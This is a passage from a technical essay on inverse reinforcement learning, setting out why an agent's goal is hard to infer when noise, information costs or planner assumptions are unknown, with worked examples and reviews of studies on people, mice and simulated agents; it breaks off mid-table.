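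### Wrong predictions when something changes

An analyst who chooses the wrong explanation can still predict the agent's actions just as well while the environment stays the same. She may go wrong if she uses the inferred reward to predict its actions after the environment changes. If she assumed noise, she expects the agent's liking for action 1 to persist. But the agent's bonus for action 1 disappears if the states become equally common, and moves to action 2 if state 2 becomes the common one.

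A change in the reward causes a similar error. If we subtract 0.2 points from the reward for action 1 in the 60/40 environment, the analyst who treats the liking for action 1 as fixed predicts that its overall use will fall from 70 percent to 66 percent. It actually falls to 54 percent, because the penalty makes action 1 less attractive in itself and the bonus also shrinks as the agent uses the action less.

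Steiner, Stewart and Matějka (2017), in *Rational Inattention Dynamics*, showed that the problem also arises when an agent chooses repeatedly while the state changes. Economists commonly fit such data with the dynamic logit, a Boltzmann policy whose values include future rewards. Steiner and colleagues found that the best policy for an agent penalized for using information is a dynamic logit with an added term. The term depends on what the agent has done before but not directly on the state, and it acts as a penalty on any action that the agent rarely takes in its current position. The two models fit the observed choices equally well but make different predictions about what would happen if circumstances changed.

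Steiner and colleagues illustrate this with a 1987 study in which John Rust estimated how a bus company weighs the cost of replacing an engine against the expected loss from a breakdown. Rust then predicted how many engines the company would buy at other prices. They argue that his method underestimates how strongly demand responds to price if costly information plays an important part in such decisions. A higher price discourages the company both from buying a new engine and from checking whether the old one needs replacing.

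They make the same argument about migration. Kennan and Walker estimated in 2011 that moving in search of higher income has surprisingly large costs. Part of those costs could be the effort of finding out about wages elsewhere. If so, a moving subsidy would have a larger effect than Kennan and Walker predicted, because it would also give people a reason to look into those wages. Both examples show how much a prediction can depend on an assumption that the choice data don't test, though neither shows that information costs are in fact large in these settings.

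An apparent preference for leaving things as they are can arise in the same way. In another of their examples, an agent tries to match the state in each of two periods, with β = 1. If the probability that the state changes between the periods is below about 0.16, the agent gathers information only in the first period and repeats its action in the second, even if the state has changed. The agent has no preference for sticking with its choices, though an outside observer might conclude that it does.

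Steiner and colleagues also explain how to remove the extra term. An analyst fits the dynamic logit, computes the term from how often the agent takes each action after each history, and subtracts it. This gives the right reward function if the agent has an information price. If the agent is instead noisy and has real likes and dislikes, the correction removes part of its goal.

The noise and information readings can also make different predictions when an option is added. If an agent's evaluations are noisy, an extra option can never make it more likely to choose one of the old ones. Matějka and McKay show that an extra option can have this effect if gathering information lowers the agent's score. Suppose that state 1 occurs 70 percent of the time and exp(β) is still 3. A safe option always pays half a point, and a gamble pays 1 point in state 2 and nothing in state 1. Learning about the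 state isn't worthwhile, so the agent always takes the safe option. Now add a third option that pays 1 point in state 1 and loses 1 point in state 2. This makes learning about the state worthwhile, and the gamble becomes attractive when the agent's information suggests that state 2 is likely. The agent now takes the gamble 36 percent of the time.

### Policies that never take some actions

So far we have assumed that the policy gives every action a positive probability. If an action has probability zero, log π(a|s) is minus infinity, so the reward function that explained the policy by noise no longer exists. A Boltzmann agent with finite rewards and a finite β can come as close as we like to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, but it can't match one exactly.

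If an agent has a penalty on information, it takes any action with p(a) above zero with some probability in every state, and never takes the others. The working thermostat always heats when it is cold and never when it is warm, so it can't have a positive information penalty unless its rewards are infinite. Its behavior is still consistent with indifference, as any policy is.

An observer has a limited record, so they can't establish that an action's probability is exactly zero. An action that the agent takes 3 percent of the time in a state has about a 5 percent chance of never appearing in 100 visits to that state. The inferred rewards are sensitive to such rare events. With two actions, one error in 100 choices implies a reward difference of 4.6/β, and one in 1,000 implies 6.9/β.

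If the agent never errs, its behavior shows which action is best in each state but not by how much. Cao and colleagues note that we could assign any positive reward to the action the agent takes in each state and zero to the others. The working thermostat might value a heated cold room a thousand times as much as an unheated warm one, or the other way round. A Boltzmann agent's mistakes make its goal easier to infer, because their frequencies show how much worse it considers each alternative, at least relative to the others.

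An agent that takes the same action in every state is a special case, because an information price can produce this policy exactly. In the two-state example, an agent facing an information price always takes action 1 once state 1 occurs at least 75 percent of the time, while a Boltzmann agent still errs a quarter of the time. An observer who sees only action 1 learns that no information was worth its price, but many goals are consistent with this. If state 1 occurs 80 percent of the time and β is 1.1, the policy is optimal for any matching reward between zero and about 1.26 points, so the agent might be indifferent or might value a correct answer more than the agent we began with.

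## What can inverse reinforcement learning recover when the agent's limits are unknown?

In the two-state example, the analyst had good data but mistook a habit for a liking because they assumed the wrong *planner*. A planner is the map from a reward function to a policy, and it includes everything about the agent except its goal, such as how noisily it chooses, how much information it can use, how far ahead it looks and what it believes. IRL has to know or assume the planner to infer a reward function from a policy. Noise and limited capacity are part of the planner, while a simple goal is part of the reward function, so deciding which of them explains an agent's behavior means deciding how much of its policy to attribute to each.

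### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

In most environments an agent's action affects the next state, so the agent has to weigh later rewards against immediate ones. A point that arrives one step later counts as γ points now, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1.

A delivery robot with discount factor γ = 0.9 earns points for delivering parcels. To speed up its learning, an engineer wants to add a bonus for going from the depot to the street, but a plain bonus might teach the robot to go in and out all day. She can avoid this by giving each place s a number Υ(s), its potential, and adding γΥ(s′) − Υ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. If the depot has potential 0 and the street has potential 5, going out earns 4.5 points. Going back loses 5 points one step later, which count as 4.5 now, so the round trip earns nothing. The discounted bonuses add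 up to −Υ of the starting place, whatever the robot does.

This is *potential shaping*. Andrew Ng and co-authors showed in 1999 that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, as Cao and colleagues recount. An observer therefore can't tell from an agent's behavior whether its reward contains such a term. Cao and colleagues study noisy agents with a known β. For these agents, potential shaping is also the only ambiguity that remains in a single environment, if we write the reward as a function of state and action. The arbitrary function v in their result is a potential with its sign reversed.

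The ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds for all the standard planners, but that nobody can guarantee the inferred reward will work in a new environment. For example, a program that records the robot's rewards by state and action might assign the 4.5 points to the act of walking out of the depot. If someone then locks the door, the robot stays in the depot when it tries to leave. The true shaping term for staying there is 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, but the recorded reward still gives 4.5 points for every attempt, so a robot that maximized it could keep walking into the door.

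### Learning more from several environments

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's goal. Representational ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, covers the units of the reward and the possibility that the agent is completely indifferent. Experimental unidentifiability, which the right experiment can remove, arises because the agent hasn't yet faced a choice where two candidate goals call for different actions. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also place some value on a square y along the way. The observer can find out by moving the walls until x is far away and y is close.

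If the experimenter can build any environment she likes, a few experiments are enough to measure how much the agent values each state. She first finds the best state through a knockout tournament. In each round she pairs the remaining candidates and lets the agent stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair, which halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst state. Then, in each remaining state, she offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Suppose a state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The agent refuses a gamble with a 50 percent chance of the best state, accepts one with a 75 percent chance and refuses one with a 62.5 percent chance, so the value lies between 0.625 and 0.75. Each further gamble halves the interval. Since she can test all the states at once, about 24 experiments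 measure the value of 100 states to within a thousandth.

Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only add walls to a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point each and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method they tried was off by more than 5 points on at least one square when it used a single arrangement of walls.

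The method requires agents that never make mistakes. If an agent chooses wrongly once, the search continues in the wrong half of the interval, and later gambles can't correct the error. An agent that can't tell two states apart would also appear to value them equally.

Noise is less of a problem if the observer knows exactly how noisy the agent is. A mouse that presses a lever may like pressing it, or may like the room that the lever opens. Its choices in one environment reflect only the sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of wherever the action leads. Cao and colleagues show that a second environment is typically enough to separate the two. The reward function and β must be the same in both environments, while the discount factor or the effects of the actions must differ. In each environment, the policy gives one equation for every state and action, linking the unknown reward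 to the unknown values of the states. Subtracting one set of equations from the other removes the reward and, with n states and k actions, leaves n × k equations for 2n unknown values. If these equations determine the values in at least one environment up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant. If no reward function fits both policies, at least one of the observer's assumptions is wrong.

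This works only if the actions differ enough in their effects. The parcel sorter's actions don't, because no bin affects which parcel comes next. The k equations for each state then all put the same condition on the values, and n conditions can't determine 2n unknowns. We would never learn whether the sorter would rather receive small parcels or large ones, however many discount factors we observed it under. That matters only if somebody later gives it control over which parcels arrive. Cao and colleagues also warn that when the two environments are nearly alike in their effects, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

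A deadline can substitute for a second environment. An agent's last choice depends only on the immediate reward and the value of its final state, while earlier choices also depend on the rewards it expects later. If the reward function stays the same over time and the observer knows the final state's value, the change in behavior as the deadline approaches can reveal the reward up to a constant. For example, d + 1 steps are enough if actions have deterministic outcomes and the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state in at most d moves.

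These results assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show how quickly an estimate improves with the number n of recorded runs. They consider reward functions that are weighted sums of known features, such as the length of a route and its tolls, and again fix β in advance. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many recordings halve the error. This error leaves out combinations of weights that behavior doesn't reveal. The guarantee holds even if no reward function of the assumed form explains the agent's behavior. In that case the estimate approaches the weights that fit best, but these may not describe what the agent is after, and more data won't correct that.

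### When any planner is possible

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences if she knows nothing about its planner. They assumed that she knows the environment and the agent's complete policy, so she can already predict everything the agent will do.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove this, consider a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy. A working thermostat's behavior is therefore compatible with the goal of a warm house or a freezing one.

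This is a problem for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy a helper follows, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose under any reward function. This follows from comparing the reward function that has the widest gap between its best and worst policies with that function's negative. The best policy for one is the worst for the other, so the helper's losses under the two add up to the gap, and at least one loss must be half the gap or more.

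Some of the compatible pairs of planner and reward function are strange but very simple. For the thermostat they look like this.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the same policy for every reward function | Zero everywhere | Its behavior is a fixed response that serves no goal |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the thermostat does, 0 for anything else | It perfectly achieves a goal that consists of its own actions |
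| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the thermostat does, 0 for anything else | Each of its actions is the worst possible one for its goal |

Adding environments doesn't rule these pairs out, because a new environment adds states to the policy, and the indifferent planner returns the longer policy just as it returned the shorter one. Even among sensible explanations, an agent that maximizes a reward and one that minimizes its negative make the same choice in every one of Amin and Singh's gambles, so the experimenter could measure the goal to within a thousandth and still not know whether the agent was seeking or avoiding it.

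Scientists often choose the simplest of several possible explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Applying the planner in a compatible pair to its reward function produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But each of the three pairs in the table adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. Turning any pair into its negative takes only two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

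The remaining step of the argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They think any pair we would accept as a reasonable account of a human is more complex than the three in the table, because it must contain information that the policy lacks. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of their planner would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People disagree about what counts as a mistake in such cases, and the same person may answer differently when the questions come in a different order. We can't settle these disagreements from the policy alone.

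Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show this for a measure that adds a program's running time to its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but it would still allow a pair that combines the indifferent pair in half of the states with the greedy pair in the other half.

### How much depends on allowing any planner?

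The theorem relies on planners that hardly anyone would propose for a real agent, such as a mouse or a commuter. If we require that an agent do better by its own reward function than random choice would, we exclude the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs. The greedy pair remains because its actions are optimal under its own reward function. To exclude it, we must also assume something about rewards, for instance that they depend on the states an agent reaches and not on the actions it takes. Amin and Singh assume this, together with a perfect planner, and recover the reward function except for its units. So the theorem shows that an observer must assume something about the planner or the reward, but the assumption need not be strong. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a minimal set of assumptions and enough data will be enough. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what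 counts as rational, and they argue that people must already share some of them, since people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes.

The claim about environments depends even more on the range of planners. If the observer has narrowed the planner down to a few candidates, the agent's behavior in a new environment can show which is right. In the two-state example, suppose one observer assumes noise and another assumes an information price. Because each assumes a definite planner, they predict different behavior once both states are equally common, and a single experiment can decide between them.

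The argument about simplicity shows only that the degenerate pairs are within some constant number of bits of the simplest pair, in a programming language that we find reasonable. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. The prior may therefore strongly favor one pair, but not necessarily the correct one. If an artificial agent really does consist of a short planner and a simple goal, the correct pair is also close to the simplest, so the prior doesn't count against it but still doesn't single it out.

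An indifferent planner takes the same actions whatever its reward. It can be a correct model of an agent whose actions depend little on its situation, although it is an absurd model of most people. For example, a thermostat with a stuck relay does the same thing whatever reward its designers intended.

One way to resolve the ambiguity is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and believe from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confident manner that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, and Alice is rational given her beliefs in either case. She acts the same way but uses a different algorithm for each goal. If she wants money, she estimates her chance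 of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 percent. If she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates it from his behavior and calls if it is below 50 percent. Anyone who could read her algorithm could tell which goal she has, but they would need to know what its internal variables stand for, and patterns of activity in a brain don't have the helpful labels that variables in a computer program may have.

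### Assuming some things and inferring the rest

The two-state agent shows how much an observer's conclusions can depend on her assumptions. Its policy gives odds of 7 to 1 for action 1 in state 1 and odds of 9 to 7 for action 2 in state 2. From these two numbers, the observer may want to work out four: the value of the right action in each state, β, and the agent's default probability of taking action 1. She must therefore get two of the four from somewhere else. If she assumes that the right action is worth 1 point in both states, the product of the two odds is 9, which equals exp(2β), so β is about 1.1. The ratio of the odds is 49/9, which is the square of the default's odds, so the default is 7 to 3 in favor of action 1. If she instead assumes that β is 1.1 and the default is even, she infers the agent's spurious liking for action 1 from the same data.

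*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) turns this into a general method. The observer chooses which parameters of the planner and the reward function to fix, and infers the rest. Ordinary IRL fixes the planner and infers the reward. Someone studying doctors could instead fix the reward at what medical guidelines recommend, then infer how consistently a doctor pursues it and whether the doctor is optimistic about how patients will fare.

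Their main example, inverse bounded rational control, imposes three information penalties on the agent. The first is for choosing actions that depart from a default, such as standard clinical practice, and corresponds to the penalty of 1/β in Ortega and Braun's model. The second is for acting on a picture of the world that departs from what the evidence supports. The third is for changing beliefs a great deal in response to a new observation. A doctor who orders the same test for every patient may face a high penalty for departing from routine, or may be slow to update her beliefs about each patient. This model gives each of these explanations its own parameter, whereas a single measure of policy complexity would merge them.

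Jarrett and colleagues describe a doctor *as if* she were solving a particular problem, and they don't claim that the fitted parameters describe what happens in her head. The investigator chooses the fixed parameters, including the goal. This is a fair way to compare two doctors by a common standard, but it can't show that either of them has that goal. If a doctor has a different aim, her pursuit of it will appear in the results as inflexibility or bias.

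We can try to learn the agent's planner from its behavior instead of assuming it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah and colleagues (2019) first learn how an agent behaves on tasks where its reward is known, then use the learned planner to infer its reward on other tasks. This helps distinguish a goal from its opposite, because an agent that succeeds at the known tasks is not minimizing its reward. In another version no rewards are known, so the learned planner starts out noisy but roughly rational and then adapts to the agent's systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann considered the approach a promising first try, while Skalse and Abate report that it met significant practical difficulties. It also assumes that the planner is the same on both sets of tasks, but a person who plans carefully in a short laboratory game may have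 much less attention to spare at work. The rewards on the first set of tasks are also known only if the agent cares about nothing else while doing them.

A narrower approach is to assume a family of planners that differ in a single limit. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer both an agent's goal and how much computation it can use. This is possible because limited computation and lack of interest can lead to different behavior. An agent that looks only three moves ahead will miss a prize five moves away but take it when it is two moves away, while an agent that doesn't want the prize will ignore it at any distance. To distinguish them, the observer needs to see how the agent acts at both distances, and the family has to include the agent's true limit.

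The observer can also report every reward function that fits the data instead of choosing one. Amin and Singh do this for agents that act optimally. Each experiment rules out some reward functions, and they choose the next environment to shrink the remaining set as much as possible. Krishnamurthy (2025) obtains such sets from revealed-preference tests, which come from economics and check whether any goal could make a series of choices optimal. Reporting a set is appropriate for an agent that always takes the same action, because many goals fit its policy. If the set is empty, no goal can explain the data under the assumed kind of planner.

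### When the assumed planner is wrong

All of these methods assume something about the planner, and the assumption will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate therefore studied how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They considered the planners that most IRL methods assume: an optimal policy, the Boltzmann policy, and a policy that maximizes reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. For each, they proved necessary and sufficient conditions for the inferred reward to stay reliable despite a given error. A wrong β only rescales the reward, but even a small mistake about the discount factor, or about how actions change the state, can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

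Potential shaping helps explain why. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 but the analyst believes it is 0.95. Under her assumption, adding 0.95Υ(s′) − Υ(s) to the reward doesn't change the optimal behavior, so she can't rule out this addition by observing the agent, however large the potential Υ is. With the true discount factor, only 0.9Υ(s′) − Υ(s) leaves the optimal behavior unchanged, and the remaining 0.05Υ(s′) is a real reward for reaching certain states. If the street outside the depot has a potential of 1,000, the analyst's reward function gives a robot 50 extra points each time it arrives there.

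The error can be serious even without large potentials. Suppose an agent in Amin and Singh's maze is indifferent between x, eleven steps away, and y, four steps away, and would stay in whichever square it reached. If its discount factor is 0.8, y must be worth 21 percent (0.8⁷) as much as x. An analyst who believes the discount factor is 0.9 will infer 48 percent. If the agent instead always goes to y because it can plan only ten steps ahead, it never takes x into account, and y might be worth only 1 percent as much. An analyst who assumes unlimited planning and a discount factor of 0.8 will mistake this limit for a preference and still infer at least 21 percent.

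Better planners can still be useful under this theory. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who built several known human biases into IRL. Assuming the wrong planner could produce large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the planner became more accurate.

### When apparent noise means a missing goal

The observer's model of the reward can also be wrong, because she usually compares a limited list of possible goals and the agent's real goal may not be on it. The parcel sorter, for example, cares only about size and tosses a coin for the destination. The observer assumes a Boltzmann policy and finds the best-fitting β for each goal she can think of.

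| Goal considered | Parcels sorted correctly by that goal | Best-fitting β |
|---|---|---|
| Right destination | 50% | 0 |
| Right size and destination | 50% | 1.1 |
| Right size | 100% | No upper limit |

If she hasn't thought of the goal in the last row, her best explanation is a sorter that cares about both features and makes a mistake half the time. The noise in this explanation comes entirely from the missing goal. Once she adds that goal to her list, her best explanation is a sorter that makes no mistakes.

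*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu et al., 2020) uses a low fitted β as a warning of this kind. Suppose a person pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, but the robot's list of possible goals includes nothing about laptops. If β is fixed at a high value, the robot's software must attribute the push to a listed goal, and so learns something false. If the software estimates β along with the goal, β comes out low for every listed goal. It can then treat the push as weak evidence about those goals and change its estimate little.

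A low β may be due to real noise. A noisy sorter with β at 1.1 puts half of the parcels into the correct bin, as the coin-tossing sorter does, so the fitted β is the same for both. But the coin-tossing sorter never gets the size wrong, while the noisy one does so for one parcel in three. The noisy sorter has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of sorting 20 parcels in a row without a size error. When errors follow a pattern like this, the observer should look for a goal that explains it before attributing them to noise.

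A high β also doesn't show that she has found the right goal. The greedy pair rewards an agent for whatever it does, so it fits any deterministic policy with an unlimited β. A goal she adds to the list after seeing the data should therefore also predict choices she didn't use to find it. Suppose the sorter starts to receive medium-sized parcels and gets two new bins for them. If its goal is to match sizes, it will put the medium parcels in the new bins. She can't predict where they will go from a reward function copied from its past behavior.

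## What does a reward-complexity frontier reveal about an agent's goal?

IRL starts with an assumption about the planner and infers a reward function. To use a reward-complexity frontier, a researcher instead starts by choosing a reward function, then calculates the most reward that a policy could earn at each level of complexity and checks how close a real agent comes. Researchers have mostly used frontiers to judge whether people and animals use limited information efficiently. An agent's distance from the frontier may not show whether it is pursuing the chosen reward or something else.

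### Computing the frontier

To draw a frontier, we need the reward Q(s,a) for every state and action and the probability p(s) of every state. For a given β, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best policy by repeating two steps. It computes the policy from the default p(a), then replaces the default with that policy's average over states. The first default can be anything that gives every action some probability. Each round raises the agent's total (reward minus the penalty for information) or leaves it the same.

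The two-state agent earns a point when its action matches the state. Suppose state 1 occurs 60 percent of the time and exp(β) = 3. If the default probability of action 1 starts at 0.5, the first policy takes action 1 with probability 0.75 in state 1 and 0.25 in state 2, so the new default probability is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. The next rounds give 0.587, 0.615 and 0.635, and the value eventually settles at 0.70. The final policy has an average reward of 0.75 and a complexity of 0.16 bits, which together give one point on the frontier. Repeating the calculation with β from low to high gives the other points.

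| β | p(1) | Policy complexity | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | 1.00 | 0 bits | 0.60 |
| 1.1 | 0.70 | 0.16 bits | 0.75 |
| 2.2 | 0.63 | 0.50 bits | 0.90 |
| 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.89 bits | 0.99 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0.97 bits | 1.00 |

The curve is steep at first and then flattens. Its slope at the point where an agent stops is 1/β, the extra reward the agent requires per additional nat of information. An agent stops on the steep part if this requirement is high and goes further if it is low.

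The frontier also depends on how often each state occurs. As Lai and Gershman note, people can earn more reward at the same policy complexity when some states are more common than others. With 0.35 bits, the parcel sorter can be right 81 percent of the time if 70 percent of parcels are small ones for home addresses, but only 58 percent of the time if all four kinds are equally common.

### How near is near?

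Researchers plot each agent as a point, with policy complexity on the horizontal axis and average reward on the vertical axis. Reward is easy to measure, but policy complexity is harder because, in any short record, actions correlate slightly with states by chance. For an agent that ignores the state, with four states, four actions and 100 choices, the simplest estimate of complexity is about 0.06 bits too high on average. Underestimating complexity can put an agent above the frontier, where no agent can really be. A few of the mouse sessions that Gershman and Lak plotted fell there.

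Gershman and Lai reported two measures of how close people came to the frontier: each person's vertical distance from it, and the correlation between what people earned and what the frontier allows at their policy complexity. A high correlation is weaker evidence of closeness than it sounds, because the correlation would be perfect even if everyone earned exactly half of what the frontier allows.

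An agent can come very close to the frontier without making the trade-off that the frontier describes, because policies with similar reward and the same complexity can behave very differently. For example, a Boltzmann agent with β = 1.1 in the 60/40 environment is right 75 percent of the time in both states and has a policy complexity of 0.18 bits. The highest reward possible at that complexity is 0.763, so the agent falls short by less than 2 percent. Yet the policy that earns this reward is right 88 percent of the time in state 1 and only 59 percent of the time in state 2.

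### People who learn simpler policies

Gershman and Lai reanalyzed an experiment to find out whether people with schizophrenia balance reward against effort efficiently. The participants were 49 patients and 36 healthy volunteers of similar age, gender, race and parental education. On each trial, a participant saw a picture and pressed one of three keys, only one of which was correct for that picture. There were 13 blocks, each with two to six pictures, and each picture appeared 9 to 15 times.

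The correlation with the frontier was 0.94 for the volunteers and 0.92 for the patients. The patients had simpler policies and fell further below the frontier than the volunteers, especially in blocks with many pictures. But in both groups, people with simpler policies fell further below the frontier, and a single fitted curve described the two groups better than separate curves did. So the patients did about as well as volunteers whose policies were equally simple.

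The frontier in this study is calculated as if participants knew the correct key for every picture, but the real participants had to learn it. Gershman and Lai therefore fitted a simulated learner, penalized for policy complexity, to each person's data. Learners that changed their policies too quickly after each outcome ended up further below the frontier, and the patients' fitted learning rates were higher. Gershman and Lai conclude that imperfect learning can explain the shortfall. But their simulated learners were slower than real people and did not reproduce how the shortfall grew with the number of pictures.

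The experiment also left the form of the limit unclear. Average policy complexity was roughly the same in blocks with few pictures and blocks with many, as expected under a fixed ceiling. But a model with a fixed β fitted the choices better than one that adjusted β to hold complexity constant. The two models were hard to tell apart because holding complexity constant required changing β by only about 0.04.

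Gershman and Lai suggest that a patient's weak response to reward may partly reflect a preference rather than an impairment, in which case doctors would have less reason to try to change it. We can't tell from the frontier alone whether this is so, because a person who dislikes effort and a person who cares little about points in a laboratory game can be at the same point on it.

### Mice working for water

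Gershman and Lak analyzed 55 sessions from five mice. The striped pattern varied in contrast, which gave nine states. A correct answer on one side earned twice as much water as one on the other, and the side with the larger reward changed between blocks. The frontier therefore depends on the assumptions that a mouse seeks water and that a double portion is worth twice as much to it.

The median shortfall of 3.1 percent is small, but the two-state example shows that a purely noisy agent can come that close too. The pattern of the mice's choices is better evidence. In sessions when a mouse turned the wheel one way more often overall, it also turned it that way more often at a given contrast. When Gershman and Lak removed p(a) from the fitted policy, the fit became much worse, raising the Bayesian information criterion, a score that increases with a model's misfit and its number of parameters,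 by 378 points. But they estimated p(a) from the same sessions, and a mouse that simply preferred turning the wheel to the right would show a similar pattern.

Gershman and Lak also had recordings of dopamine neurons, whose activity reflects whether an outcome is better or worse than expected. After allowing for the amount of water and the expected reward, they found that the neurons responded less to an outcome when the mouse's action used more information about the state, meaning that the action was much more likely in that state than overall. If these responses drive learning, they would steer a mouse away from complex policies. In sessions when the neurons responded more strongly to water, the β fitted to the mouse's choices also tended to be higher, with a correlation of 0.33. This is some evidence from outside the choice data that the planner includes a penalty for using information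 about the state, but it doesn't test whether the mouse cares only about water.

### Simulated agents and a curve of learned policies

Researchers at least know which rewards a simulated agent learned from. Wu and Sims trained their grid-world agents with a version of SARSA, a standard algorithm that updates an action's value using the reward it brings and the value of the agent's next action. At each step they subtracted an information penalty from the reward, equal to a weight times ln[π(a|s)/p(a)], where p(a) was a running average of the agent's own actions. On the map with holes, reaching the goal earned 10 points, falling into a hole lost 10, and each step lost 1. On the other map, stepping off the cliff lost 100. Wu and Sims varied the penalty's weight from 0 to 5, trained each agent on 1,000 attempts at crossing the grid, tested it on 100 more, and averaged the results over 50 random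 starts.

Agents with more complex policies earned more reward on both maps. Wu and Sims call the curve an empirical frontier, but it connects the average results of learned policies, and they did not compare it with a calculated optimum. Their agents also chose actions by a Boltzmann rule, so even those with no penalty on information made some random errors. A better learning algorithm might earn more reward at the same policy complexity. Another agent on this curve would therefore be about as efficient as these SARSA agents, which may not be efficient.

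The choice of environment also matters. When Wu and Sims had agents work through 20 different maps in a row, a high penalty on information made performance drop less after each change of map, but it also lowered the reward the agents received once they had settled in. A researcher who measured only settled performance would see the disadvantage of the agents' simple policies and miss the benefit.

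### The frontier presupposes a goal

Drawing a reward-complexity frontier requires choosing a reward function first. Comparing an agent with the frontier therefore tests two claims at once, that the agent pursues that reward and that it uses its information efficiently. If the agent falls below the frontier, at least one claim is wrong, but the plot doesn't show which.

The parcel sorter that cares only about size is an extreme case. With four equally common kinds of parcel, the best policy using 1 bit earns about 0.81 points of the intended reward, while this sorter earns 0.50. A sorter that ignores the labels earns 0.25, so the size sorter gets less than half of the improvement possible with 1 bit. On the frontier for its own reward, however, it earns the full 1 point with 1 bit, which is the most any policy can earn. We can't identify the sorter's actual goal from its position relative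 to the intended-reward frontier, because a sorter that cares only about destination would also use 1 bit and earn 0.50 points.

The shape of the curve depends on the goal too. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to study agents that start in the center of a three-by-three grid and have to reach a reward in one of two places. Their curves show how closely a limited agent can copy the optimal policy. The grid and the possible moves stay the same while the two places vary. When the places are on opposite edges, 1 bit is nearly enough, since the agent only has to know whether to go up or down, but performance drops sharply below that. When they are neighboring corners, perfect performance takes more information, but an agent with very little information does better than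 it would with opposite edges because the two routes have more in common.

A capacity limit can also make an agent look as though it had a simple goal. Turner and colleagues found that when one of the two places was closer to the start, agents with little capacity favored it, and favored it more when the reward appeared there more often. An observer could easily conclude that such an agent didn't want the reward at the farther place.

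Being on the frontier doesn't establish an agent's goal, because any policy that gives every action some probability in every state is on the frontier of some reward function. The noisy two-state agent falls just short of the frontier for matching the state, but it is exactly on the frontier for a reward that also penalizes action 1 by 0.18 points. A researcher who is confident that the agent cares only about matching will attribute the small shortfall to noise, but without that confidence she could equally well attribute it to a dislike of action 1.

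### Little information gives little evidence

An agent with high policy complexity is unlikely to reach the frontier by accident. There are 24 ways to give each of the four kinds of parcel its own bin, all with a policy complexity of 2 bits. Only one earns the full point, and the average is 0.25. A sorter that reaches the frontier at 2 bits could still have a narrower goal, such as getting the size right, since perfect sorting achieves that too.

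An agent that always takes the same action uses zero bits, and it is on the frontier of every reward function for which that action is best on average. Suppose 70 percent of parcels are small ones for home addresses, the other three kinds make up 10 percent each, and a sorter puts everything in the small-home bin. It earns 0.70 points per parcel on average, the most that any policy can earn without looking at the parcels. But the sorter would also be on the frontier if it cared only about size, only about destination, or about nothing at all, or if it valued a correctly sorted rare parcel up to seven times as much as a correctly sorted common one.

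If all actions are equally good on average, every policy that ignores the state is on the frontier. Malloy and colleagues mention two such policies, acting at random in every state and taking the same action in every state.

Measurement error also distorts the comparison most at low policy complexity, because the frontier is steep near zero. For the thermostat whose room is cold half the time, the frontier rises from 0.50 to 0.60 points an hour within the first 0.03 bits. If a thermostat ignores the temperature and we overestimate its policy complexity by 0.03 bits, it will seem to fall 0.10 points an hour short of the frontier. Errors like this might account for some of the larger shortfall that Gershman and Lai found in people with simple policies. Their estimator reduces this error by assuming that most combinations of picture and key are rare, but that assumption suits accurate participants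 better than people who press keys almost at random.

### Comparing frontiers for several goals

One frontier tests only one assumed goal, so a natural solution is to draw a frontier for each plausible goal and see which frontier the agent comes closest to. This works well for the sorters with 1 bit and equally common parcels.

| Candidate goal | Frontier at 1 bit | Noisy sorter, β = 2.55 | Sorter that cares only about size |
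|---|---|---|---|
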